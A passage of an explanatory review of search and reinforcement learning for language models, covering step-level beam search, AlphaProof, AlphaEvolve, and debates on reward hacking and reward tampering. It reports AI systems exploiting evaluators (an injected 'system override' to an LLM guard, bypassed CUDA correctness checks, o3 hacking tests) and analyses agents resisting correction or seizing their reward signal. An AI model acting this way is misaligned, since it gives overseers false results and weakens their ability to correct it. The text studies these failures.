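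Their remedy deals with mistakes that similar partial answers share. If a PRM overrates one flawed argument, it will probably overrate close variants of it too, and ordinary beam search may fill the whole beam with them. Joo and Klabjan instead keep the set of partial answers with the highest value of

total score − B × √(Σ K(i, j))

K(i, j) measures the similarity of partial answers i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The sum covers every pair in the set, including each answer paired with itself. B sets how large the PRM's errors might be. If similar partial answers have similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could contain.

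With B = 0.5, two identical partial answers incur a penalty of 1.0, and two unrelated ones incur 0.71. The search therefore keeps a near-copy of the best partial answer only if the copy scores about 0.29 higher than an unrelated alternative.

Joo and Klabjan compared the methods on mathematics problems with two small language models and one PRM. Each method could work on up to 16 or 64 answers in parallel. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

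| Model | Parallel answers | Best-of-n | Step-level beam search | With similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary step-level search did no better than best-of-n in three of the four cases, even though it makes many more selections. The penalty improved step-level search in every case, by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary step-level search, but these are relative gains and depend heavily on the AIME competition problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems and the models solved few of them, so one or two more correct answers can come close to doubling the score.

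### More answers, less variety

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared step-level search with sampling complete answers independently. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any finished answer is correct. They guided the search with either a PRM or a value model trained only on final results to predict the chance of reaching the right answer.

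Search did much better than independent sampling when each produced a single finished answer. With the PRM, it led by more than 20 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. But independent sampling improved faster as the number of answers grew. With 32 answers on the harder MATH problems, it led search with the value model by about 20 points and search with the PRM by nearly 30. Search also generated about eight times as much text, because it tried eight continuations of every partial answer it kept.

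Pass@k favours variety, and a beam of similar partial answers has little, so the results don't show which method would be better for a user who sees only one answer. They do show that in 77–89% of the cases where search with the value model failed, promising partial answers had been available but the value model had ranked all of them too low to survive. Yu and colleagues called a partial answer promising if at least one of several random completions reached the correct result, which would include some lucky guesses.

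The losses were larger on harder problems. With 32 answers, search with the value model trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 24 on the hardest. The losses grew further when the hardest problems were also missing from the training data. Search is most attractive on hard problems because correct answers are rare, but the scores that guide it are also least reliable on those problems.

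### Better scores and second chances

A better-designed PRM can make step-level search clearly better than selecting whole answers. Setlur and colleagues argue that a PRM should reward progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success. If the PRM scores only the chance of success after the step, the search may keep a harmful step because the answer had started well. In one of their examples, the search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points and discards one that raises it by 20 points from a worse starting point.

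Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a different language model from the one writing the answer. If that model is too strong, it solves the problem from any starting point, and if it is too weak, it always fails, so in both cases every step looks equally useful. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the model measuring progress was of suitable strength, beam search was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete answers with an outcome reward model, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation.

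Policy-gradient training with the same scores needed about a sixth as many samples as training with rewards for final answers alone. The trained models also solved some hard problems that the starting model couldn't solve even in a very large number of attempts. This fits the earlier finding that policy gradients can reach rare behaviour when partial success earns a reward.

Later comparisons confirm that search results depend heavily on the score. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels guided beam search much worse than a value model trained only on final results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to grade partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Best-of-n improved consistently with more candidates. Beam search usually beat a single unselected answer, but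 it did worse on science questions with one 8-billion-parameter model.

Another approach lets the search undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which the PRM's scores arrive one step late, so all continuations of the same partial answer get the same score. Choosing among them by score is then no better than choosing at random. But the late score shows whether the previous step was a mistake, and a search that can delete that step can use this information.

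The paper's algorithm, VGB, does this by moving at random through the tree of partial answers. At each point it either adds a step or removes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the PRM and the language model. If it runs for long enough and the scores for complete answers are right, it produces complete answers with the intended probabilities, even when the scores for partial answers are wrong.

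Without backtracking, small errors can build up. Suppose the model should write strings of *a* and *b* at random, but the PRM overrates every string that ends in *a* by 10%. The model then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to detect over ten letters, but over 10,000 letters the output contains about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. If any string of *a* and *b* earns full reward, the extra *a*'s don't lower the reward, but they matter to a developer who wants to raise the reward without changing the model's other behaviour.

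### The empty translation

Machine translation researchers encountered the problem of searching too well before PRMs existed. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, and programs normally use beam search over words to find a probable one. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search that always finds the most probable output, and ran it on a standard English–German test set.

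For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search usually missed the top-scoring output, even with a beam width of 100, and these errors helped because that output was so often empty. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they find highly unsatisfactory.

Longer outputs tend to be less probable because an output's probability is a product with one factor for each word. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately makes a model less confident. Smoothing takes about five percentage points off the probability of each correct word. If the model would otherwise be almost certain of every word in a 30-word translation, this reduces the translation's probability to about 21%.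 An empty translation is a single end marker, so its probability has only one factor.

The result is also a reason for caution about theories of beam search that rely on a model's own probabilities. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of such a search can need far fewer samples than best-of-n when answers are long. The proof assumes that the correct answer is more probable than every alternative, by some margin, at every stage of writing, but the translation models did not meet this condition on most sentences. The paper also shows that without this condition, a search with a beam width of one in some cases loses the correct answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

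### Why DeepSeek went back to plain reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek tried both PRMs and tree search while building its reasoning model R1, and abandoned both. The researchers modelled the tree search on AlphaZero's training loop. They prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps, searched over these steps, and used the resulting answers to train both the model and the value estimate that guided the search.

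They give two reasons for the failure. There are vastly more possible texts than possible lines of play in chess, and the value model guides every step, so the search is only as good as that model, which proved hard to train. Tree search could still improve answers when they paired it with a value model trained in advance. But they couldn't repeat the loop so that each round improved on the last, which is how AlphaZero gained most of its strength.

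DeepSeek's researchers objected to PRMs partly on practical grounds, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises as the difficulty of defining a single step in general reasoning and of judging whether an intermediate step is correct. They also write that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it takes further resources. "Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim, given the gains that Setlur and colleagues report. But long training puts far more pressure on a PRM than a search over a few dozen candidates does, so a PRM that helps in the search could still fail in training.

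DeepSeek instead trained with GRPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, and used simple rules to check the final answer and its format in reasoning tasks. The model got no feedback on individual steps, but the reward was much harder to exploit.

Researchers are still trying to combine search with training. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and scores complete answers by their results. When the search finds no correct answer, the model learns from the wrong answer it was most confident in. This worked slightly better than picking a wrong answer at random. The 2026 experiments with PRMs described above also used small models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. They show that researchers are still interested in step-level search, but not whether the developers of the largest 2026 systems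 have reversed DeepSeek's choice.

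## Does search against an automatic checker find its loopholes?

Like DeepSeek's training of R1, many search systems score answers with a program, such as a proof checker, a numerical calculation or a set of software tests. Unlike a reward model, such a checker has no learned bias toward long or fluent answers. But it accepts anything that satisfies its code, and some checkers accept far more unintended solutions than others.

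### Proofs in Lean

Formal proofs are the hardest to fake. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. They build a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of goals still to prove. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the whole proof.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game in which the position is the current list of goals and assumptions, and a move is a tactic (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search based on AlphaZero's PUCT rule selects which partial proofs to extend.

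The search differs from AlphaZero's in three ways. A tactic can be any piece of text, so the search considers only tactics the network has sampled, and it samples more at positions it visits often. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search favours the one that looks hardest, since the proof needs them all. The search also never has to commit to a move, so it keeps extending the same tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

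AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove some 80 million Lean statements, which a version of Google's Gemini model had translated from about a million problems. The network learned to imitate only the tactics in successful attempts. This is closer to repeated selection and fine-tuning than to a policy gradient, although the paper's title describes it as reinforcement learning.

### Days of practice on one problem

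AlphaProof gets no credit for an unfinished proof, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. For such problems, the developers use what they call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them together with the original. The easier variants give it successes to learn from, much as easier puzzles did in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments.

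The table shows the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
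| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more tree search can't. These figures don't establish that, because even the smaller training budget is 100 times the largest search budget. Between the first two rows, each tenfold increase in search added about 4 percentage points on the IMO problems and 4.5 on the Putnam. If that rate held up to 500 TPU-days, search alone would solve about 56% and 53%, not far below the results in the last row. The gains might well level off before then, but only a search with the same budget could settle the question.

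AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including one that only five human contestants solved, after two to three days of training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and that Aristotle, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

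A sound checker also removes the optimizer's curse. Some of the 2024 problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the developers had Gemini guess 500 answers to each. A wrong answer has no proof, so it can't be selected by luck, and extra guesses only take more time. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

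Even if the kernel has no bugs, the software around it can let a false proof through. AlphaProof's environment contains two private axioms that would make a real proof unsound. One temporarily closes any goal so that the search can work on the others separately. The other helps turn a statement into its negation, by treating any statement that implies a falsehood as true. It could be used to prove any false statement, because every false statement implies a falsehood.

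A policy whose tactics could call either axiom could prove anything. The developers therefore recheck every finished proof with the standard Lean program and confirm that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

No such check can establish whether the Lean statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. If someone uses natural numbers to ask whether any number equals itself minus one, Lean will accept zero as the answer, with a valid proof. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because every conclusion follows from them. Hubert and colleagues had to correct statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, because some had contradictory assumptions and others were false. Search needs no special ability to find such mistakes, because the shortest proof often relies on one.

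Models often mistranslate problems. DeepMind's best translation process correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems at the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors did little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise. For the 2024 competition, experts translated five problems by hand, and there was one they could not translate during the whole first day.

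The developers also used AlphaProof to check translations by having it try to prove that the model's statement equalled an expert's. Lean allows a proof that any two true statements are equal, so a wrong translation can pass if AlphaProof proves both statements separately. The developers gave AlphaProof little computing time for this task, which makes such a pass less likely when the problems are hard.

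### Programs that breed

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects such as dense packings of spheres. It keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the high-scoring programs go into the next round. Each program is usually a search method itself, with perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

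Unlike best-of-n, evolution can build on partial success, and it does so without changing the language model's weights. In the earlier example of six choices in a row, each with a 10% chance of being right, evolution needs about 60 rewrites on average if every rewrite keeps the right choices so far and tries the next one. Best-of-n needs about a million complete draws. As with training, evolution has this advantage only if partial success raises the score.

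Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several, including finding a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. The researchers also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

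One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible. It always eventually produced a very irregular function that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. As a simplified example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 points. A function with height 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else would get an estimated area of 1, although its true area is 0.

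Mathematicians had already proved that the constant in this problem is at most 0.411, so a much higher score had to be false. A slightly inflated score on a problem with no proven limit would be much harder to recognise and could easily be mistaken for a discovery.

### What an exact check costs

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search for that function to step functions with fixed-width steps. A short sum gives the exact integral of such a function, so the search has nothing to exploit between the sample points. They didn't go back to the original problem, but the same restriction produced new records on several related ones.

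For other problems, they made the evaluator itself rigorous. In one, they compared a fast checker that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they call "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. For the touching spheres, rounding makes it impossible to confirm directly that no two overlap. They accepted arrangements whose total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical result to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

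The moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that fits around a corner in a corridor. In a three-dimensional version with two corners, AlphaEvolve proposes only the object's path. The evaluator starts with an object that fills the corridor and shaves off whatever would hit a wall, so the program cannot submit a shape that doesn't fit. Because standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of cuts, the researchers instead moved the object in tiny steps and counted only the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their estimate of 1.84 for the same object and 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

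All of this requires human judgement about where an evaluator might have loopholes. A 2026 study that used AlphaEvolve, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the jobs that remain for mathematicians.

### Simulators and stopwatches

Engineering problems usually reward a program for speed or low cost, provided that it does its job. That requirement is often the weak point, because a program that skips the work is faster than any program that does it.

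In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outsiders who tested the kernels couldn't confirm these gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana acknowledged the flaw in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

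*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) audits the scorers for five tasks and finds that three accept programs that skip most of the work. In one task, Cloudcast, a program has to find the cheapest routes through a network. The simulator read the link data from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so it could calculate a fraction of the plan's true cost. Running the plan again gave the same wrong cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

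Evolutionary search also spreads the loopholes it finds. In the worst run on a scheduling task, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had reached the exploit's score. Best-of-n would return such a program once, whereas an evolutionary search uses it as a parent, so its descendants crowd out legitimate programs that might have improved.

A perfect score can also come from fitting the test cases. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over agent harnesses, the code that connects a language model to its tools. One variant passed every functional and security test on the 30 tasks that guided the search, while the original harness had a combined score of 46.7 out of 100. None of that security carried over to other tasks. In separate runs with another evolutionary method, some programs hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search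 tasks. Tests on tasks the search never used can catch such fitting, but they wouldn't catch the Cloudcast exploit, which works on any network.

### When the checker contains a language model

The easiest evaluators to fool in Georgiev and colleagues' study relied on cheap language models. In one game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a model that had access to it. The model had instructions never to reveal the function, but the best programs ended up being those that tricked it into mentioning the formula fastest. The researchers fixed this by restricting the model to "yes" or "no" answers, although many of its answers were still wrong.

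In another game, three language models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules, and a program had to find a $110 prize by questioning them. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misapplied the rules. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. In later versions, the program told a guard to act as the truthful one, and the final version, which announced a system override, earned the full $110.

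The flawed checker had undervalued the correct solution, and each step towards the exploit scored slightly higher than the last. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradual scores often guide evolution better than all-or-nothing ones, but this game shows that they can also guide it to a loophole.

### The missing comparison

None of these cases shows that search finds more loopholes than policy-gradient training would have in the same evaluator. A brief literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that ran both methods against the same automatic checker and counted the exploits, though one may well exist. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO, but they used a learned reward model instead of an automatic checker. Yue and colleagues did use automatic checkers, but to count correct answers rather than exploits.

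*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* comes closest to answering this question, because it compares evolutionary search with independent sampling on the same scorers. After the audit, and with equal amounts of generated text, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it did so by 23–28%. It would be useful to know how policy-gradient training performs on the same five scorers with the exploits still in place.

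The earlier calculations suggest that search would be better at finding rare, isolated loopholes, and that either method could find a loophole if the score rises as attempts get closer to it. A fair test would plant loopholes of known rarity in a checker and give each method the same number of scored attempts.

### Loopholes found by training alone

Reinforcement learning, which for language models usually means a policy-gradient method, finds many loopholes without searching over candidates. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

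Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run that gained 20% over one weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. The model's score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. The developers became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen as much, and they found that it was exploiting the test environment. The hacks they list include scraping the web for reference solutions.

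Finished models also exploit loopholes when they face a new evaluator. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often exploited the evaluation environment in research-engineering tasks, as *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts. The rate was 70% even when the prompt asked for no shortcuts, according to a METR table reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). These results are weaker evidence about training methods than Poolside's, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained o3.

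Some of this behaviour occurs because the tests are wrong and no legitimate program can pass them, so the reward optimum has to be a hack. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, includes nine problems whose tests either accept only an arbitrary one of several valid answers or contradict the instructions. Models hacked these problems much more often than the rest.

Training can also settle on a loophole that earns little reward. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on difficult machine-learning tasks, the reward leveled off very early at a very low value, particularly with smaller models. The models had learned to shuffle the contents of the sample file that shows the answer format and submit the result. Ordinary sampling easily produced this hack, which earned a little every time, but hardly ever produced a real solution, which would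 have earned far more. The developers then had another language model inspect each program before it was run, with a reward of −0.5 for any hack it caught.

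## Is an agent that plans by tree search trying to maximise reward?

An agent that exploits a faulty test may be pursuing the reward, or it may only be repeating a trick that training reinforced. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Alex Turner and the essayist Gwern Branwen have argued about which explanation applies to agents that plan.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Because the definition concerns only the agent's choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for it.

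By this definition, best-of-n selection is a reward optimizer over the candidates it draws. If one response does the task and another gets a higher score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, selection always returns the second. The language model that wrote both responses does not need to have any goal involving reward.

### A concession and its limits

Gwern asked Turner in what sense a tree search does not optimise the reward. Turner answered that such algorithms do optimise it, and that his essay was about model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which learn without a model of the environment.

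Turner later said that this concession covered only searches that use the reward itself to score the positions they reach. AlphaZero scores most positions with a learned value network, so Turner denies that the system as a whole optimises reward or "cares about" it. On this view, AlphaZero may aim at something that accompanied reward during training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger".

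Gwern's reply compares the network to a cache, a store of earlier results that saves a program from computing them again. Adding a cache doesn't change what a function computes. Gwern adds that the network's errors have less effect as the search grows, and none once the tree contains the whole game with the true result at every ending. Gwern also points out that Go and chess programs with tree search were known for giving up territory or pieces when ahead, to make the win safer, and for taking big risks when behind. Their reward depended only on winning, not on the margin of victory.

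The evidence from play counts against one of Turner's suggestions, since a program that aimed to capture pieces would not give them up so readily. But winning is also on Turner's list, and this evidence can't show whether the program aims at winning or at the reward for winning. The two always coincide in ordinary Go, so Turner's test would require a different situation, in which the program could get one without the other.

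The argument from convergence holds for unlimited search, but KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack when it ran ten million simulations per move. The comparison with a cache has a similar weakness. A chess endgame table stores exact results, whereas a value network estimates the value of positions that no search has examined, and its estimates can differ from what a longer search would return.

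### Two altered games

Gwern describes a version of Othello in which the player can press a button labelled "win" on the first turn. An optimal agent would press it and would not need to learn anything else about Othello. If the task is to play Othello, the agent earns the reward without doing the task.

AlphaZero's search would find this button easily. Suppose the network gives it a prior of 1%, the position is otherwise even, and the exploration constant is 1.5. In an 800-simulation search, AlphaZero would first try the button after about 100 simulations, get an immediate win, and devote nearly all of the remaining 700 to it. The network's learned values hardly matter, because the reward is only one move away.

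Now suppose that a designer trains a chess program normally and then reverses the scoring, so that losing earns +1 and winning earns −1. The network still values positions by the old rule. It gives 0.8 to positions that follow a strong move and −0.8 to those that follow a blunder. Simulations that reach the end of the game use the new rule, and return −1 after the strong move and +1 after the blunder. If a share f of simulations reach the end, the average values are

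strong move: 0.8 × (1 − f) − f = 0.8 − 1.8f

blunder: −0.8 × (1 − f) + f = −0.8 + 1.8f

The blunder has the higher average only when f is above about 44%. The program plays to lose near the end of the game, but early on, when almost no simulation reaches the end, it plays to win and so earns the lowest reward.

So Turner is right about a fixed network choosing between distant outcomes, while Gwern is right about outcomes within reach of the search and about training as a whole. If the program kept training under the reversed rule, the results of its games would teach the network the new values, and it would soon play to lose from the first move. Turner's criterion is whether "most of the optimization power" comes from search on the reward itself, which allows for degrees. Neither writer offers a way to measure this, but the share of simulations that end in an actual result would be a crude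 first measure.

Another participant doubted that training would produce agents that predict the results of their actions and choose the best. Such an agent has an advantage only if its model is accurate enough, nothing in its environment exploits the model's errors, and no simpler policy does as well with the same computation. The participant cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence that the first condition isn't met even in Go. Gwern answered that policies without search are usually even more vulnerable to such attacks, and that a planner can avoid a loss it foresees, while a model-free learner has to suffer the loss before it can learn to avoid it. Gwern's answer is a good reason to expect developers to build planners, but it doesn't show what those planners will aim at.

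### A scoreboard outside the model

However long AlphaZero searches, it can't plan to tamper with the record of who won. That record is a value in a computer's memory, which someone with access could change, but AlphaZero's simulator contains only legal moves, and none of them edits that value directly. We therefore can't infer anything from its failure to tamper about what it would do if it could.

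Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

Suppose AlphaZero's simulator had an extra move that writes "win" on the scoreboard. Whether the search chooses this move depends on how the simulator computes results. If the simulator reads the scoreboard at the end of an imagined game, the move counts as an immediate win. If it applies the rules of chess to the final position, the move only wastes a turn.

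A commenter on the forum post *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* similarly distinguishes two readings of Turner's claim. The first is that an AI won't maximise anything like the reward function it was trained on. The second is that it won't maximise the number its reward module sends it. The commenter agrees with the second and expects it to hold for a large class of algorithms, but is less sure of the first.

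### Rocks, diamonds and the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues turn this distinction into a design choice. They let S be the state of the world and Θ the settings of the reward function, which can change over time. At time k, a standard agent chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where the sum runs over future times t. The alternative, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, maximises the expected value of

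Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The first agent judges each future state by the reward function that will be in place at that time, so it gains from changing that function to one that gives higher rewards. The second agent judges every future state by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from the change itself.

The example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the initial settings mistakenly give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A user corrects the settings if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip each setting itself by standing on a certain tile. The table shows what three kinds of agent do. The rewards shown are for a grid with two rocks and one diamond, after the agent has finished moving them.

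| How the agent plans | What it does | Reward it receives per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| For future reward signals | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| By the present reward function, foreseeing that a change would alter its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By the present reward function, ignoring such changes | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

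The agent that does what the designers want receives the least reward. The agent in the second row never tampers to raise its score, but it resists correction, because a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope similarly says that a trained AI would probably want control of its reward button to keep its values from changing. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

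Everitt and colleagues prove that the third kind of agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function does not affect the world directly and the reward for a state depends only on that state. The first condition can fail if others can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The third kind of agent also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents, so which design is better depends on whether accidents or agents blocking corrections are the greater worry.

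Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and use the user's corrections as evidence about it. Such an agent can plan for corrections without resisting them. But it still has a reason to seek more information, and they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

### AIXI and the source of reward

The three agents in the table all use a reward function that takes the state of the world as input. This is possible in chess, but an agent working in an office or on a street sees only part of the world, and often learns how well it is doing only from a signal that someone sends.

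Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard theoretical model of such an agent. In the set-up that *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, and all three can depend on everything that came before. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can run it, because it would need unlimited computation.

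AIXI's reward is part of its input, so controlling that input is as good as any other way of earning reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and then "wirehead" (feed itself reward) forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. Turner considers this irrelevant in practice, because real systems don't converge to AIXI as reinforcement learning makes them more capable.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the problem extends to any sufficiently advanced planner that has to learn its goal from observations. When people send a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because every reward it has received was also sent.

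Suppose the cleaning robot gets its reward from a counter on the bin. The counter has always matched the amount of rubbish, so the robot can't tell which of them its reward depends on. Ordinary work earns 0.5 per step. Tampering with the counter would take ten steps without reward, then earn 1 per step if the reward depends on the counter. If it doesn't, the robot would go back to work.

Over 10,000 steps, the robot gives up 5 units of reward by trying this and could gain 4,995, so the attempt is worthwhile if it gives the counter hypothesis a probability of more than about 0.1%. The attempt succeeds because the reward really does come from the counter. Over only 20 steps, the possible gain is 5, so the attempt at best breaks even. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or planning over short periods, as one way to avoid the problem.

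### Six assumptions and their critics

Michael Cohen later defended the paper's assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain terms, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
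4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four explain why the agent would try to control its reward. The last two support the further claim that people couldn't stop it.

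Cohen grants that the third assumption probably fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. "The world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. So even if AlphaZero had to learn where its reward came from, it would have little reason to consider the memory cell. Cohen expects agents that do economically useful work to need a model of the real world, where the bias toward the shorter description would be smaller. To justify the essay's estimate of existential risk, Cohen gives a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents, and describes all the credences as deliberately optimistic.

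Some critics object to the first assumption in the same terms as Turner's essay. They say a trained agent won't wonder where its reward comes from, because it isn't trying to maximise reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few attempts at each game to notice what earns reward and then do more of it, which amounts to deliberately optimising reward. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

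The example shows that some tasks require an agent to treat reward as evidence about what to do, but not that the agent will apply the same strategy to a job whose purpose it already knows. One commenter compares such an agent to a monk who understands that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. According to a reply in the discussion, an agent that refines its idea of success based on the reward it observes, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward whatever its deeper motives.

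Cohen also accuses the critics of treating humans as pure reinforcement learners and ignoring innate desires. A commenter points out that the critics' account includes reward circuits fixed by the genome, which could be the basis of some instincts. This dispute doesn't affect the argument about AIXI, which ranks its actions only by expected reward. A planner could refuse as the monk does only if it ranked its options in some other way.

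Cohen's essay also criticises the approach of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function could still get a high score from that function by controlling what it observes. For example, the robot might leave its reward program alone and hold a picture of a clean room in front of its camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own remedies, but Cohen objects that these need a known environment, which designers can't supply for the real world. Cohen also argues that a planner with a known reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it could change. A planner that doesn't model it that way, such as AlphaZero, never plans to change it.

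### Planning with learned values

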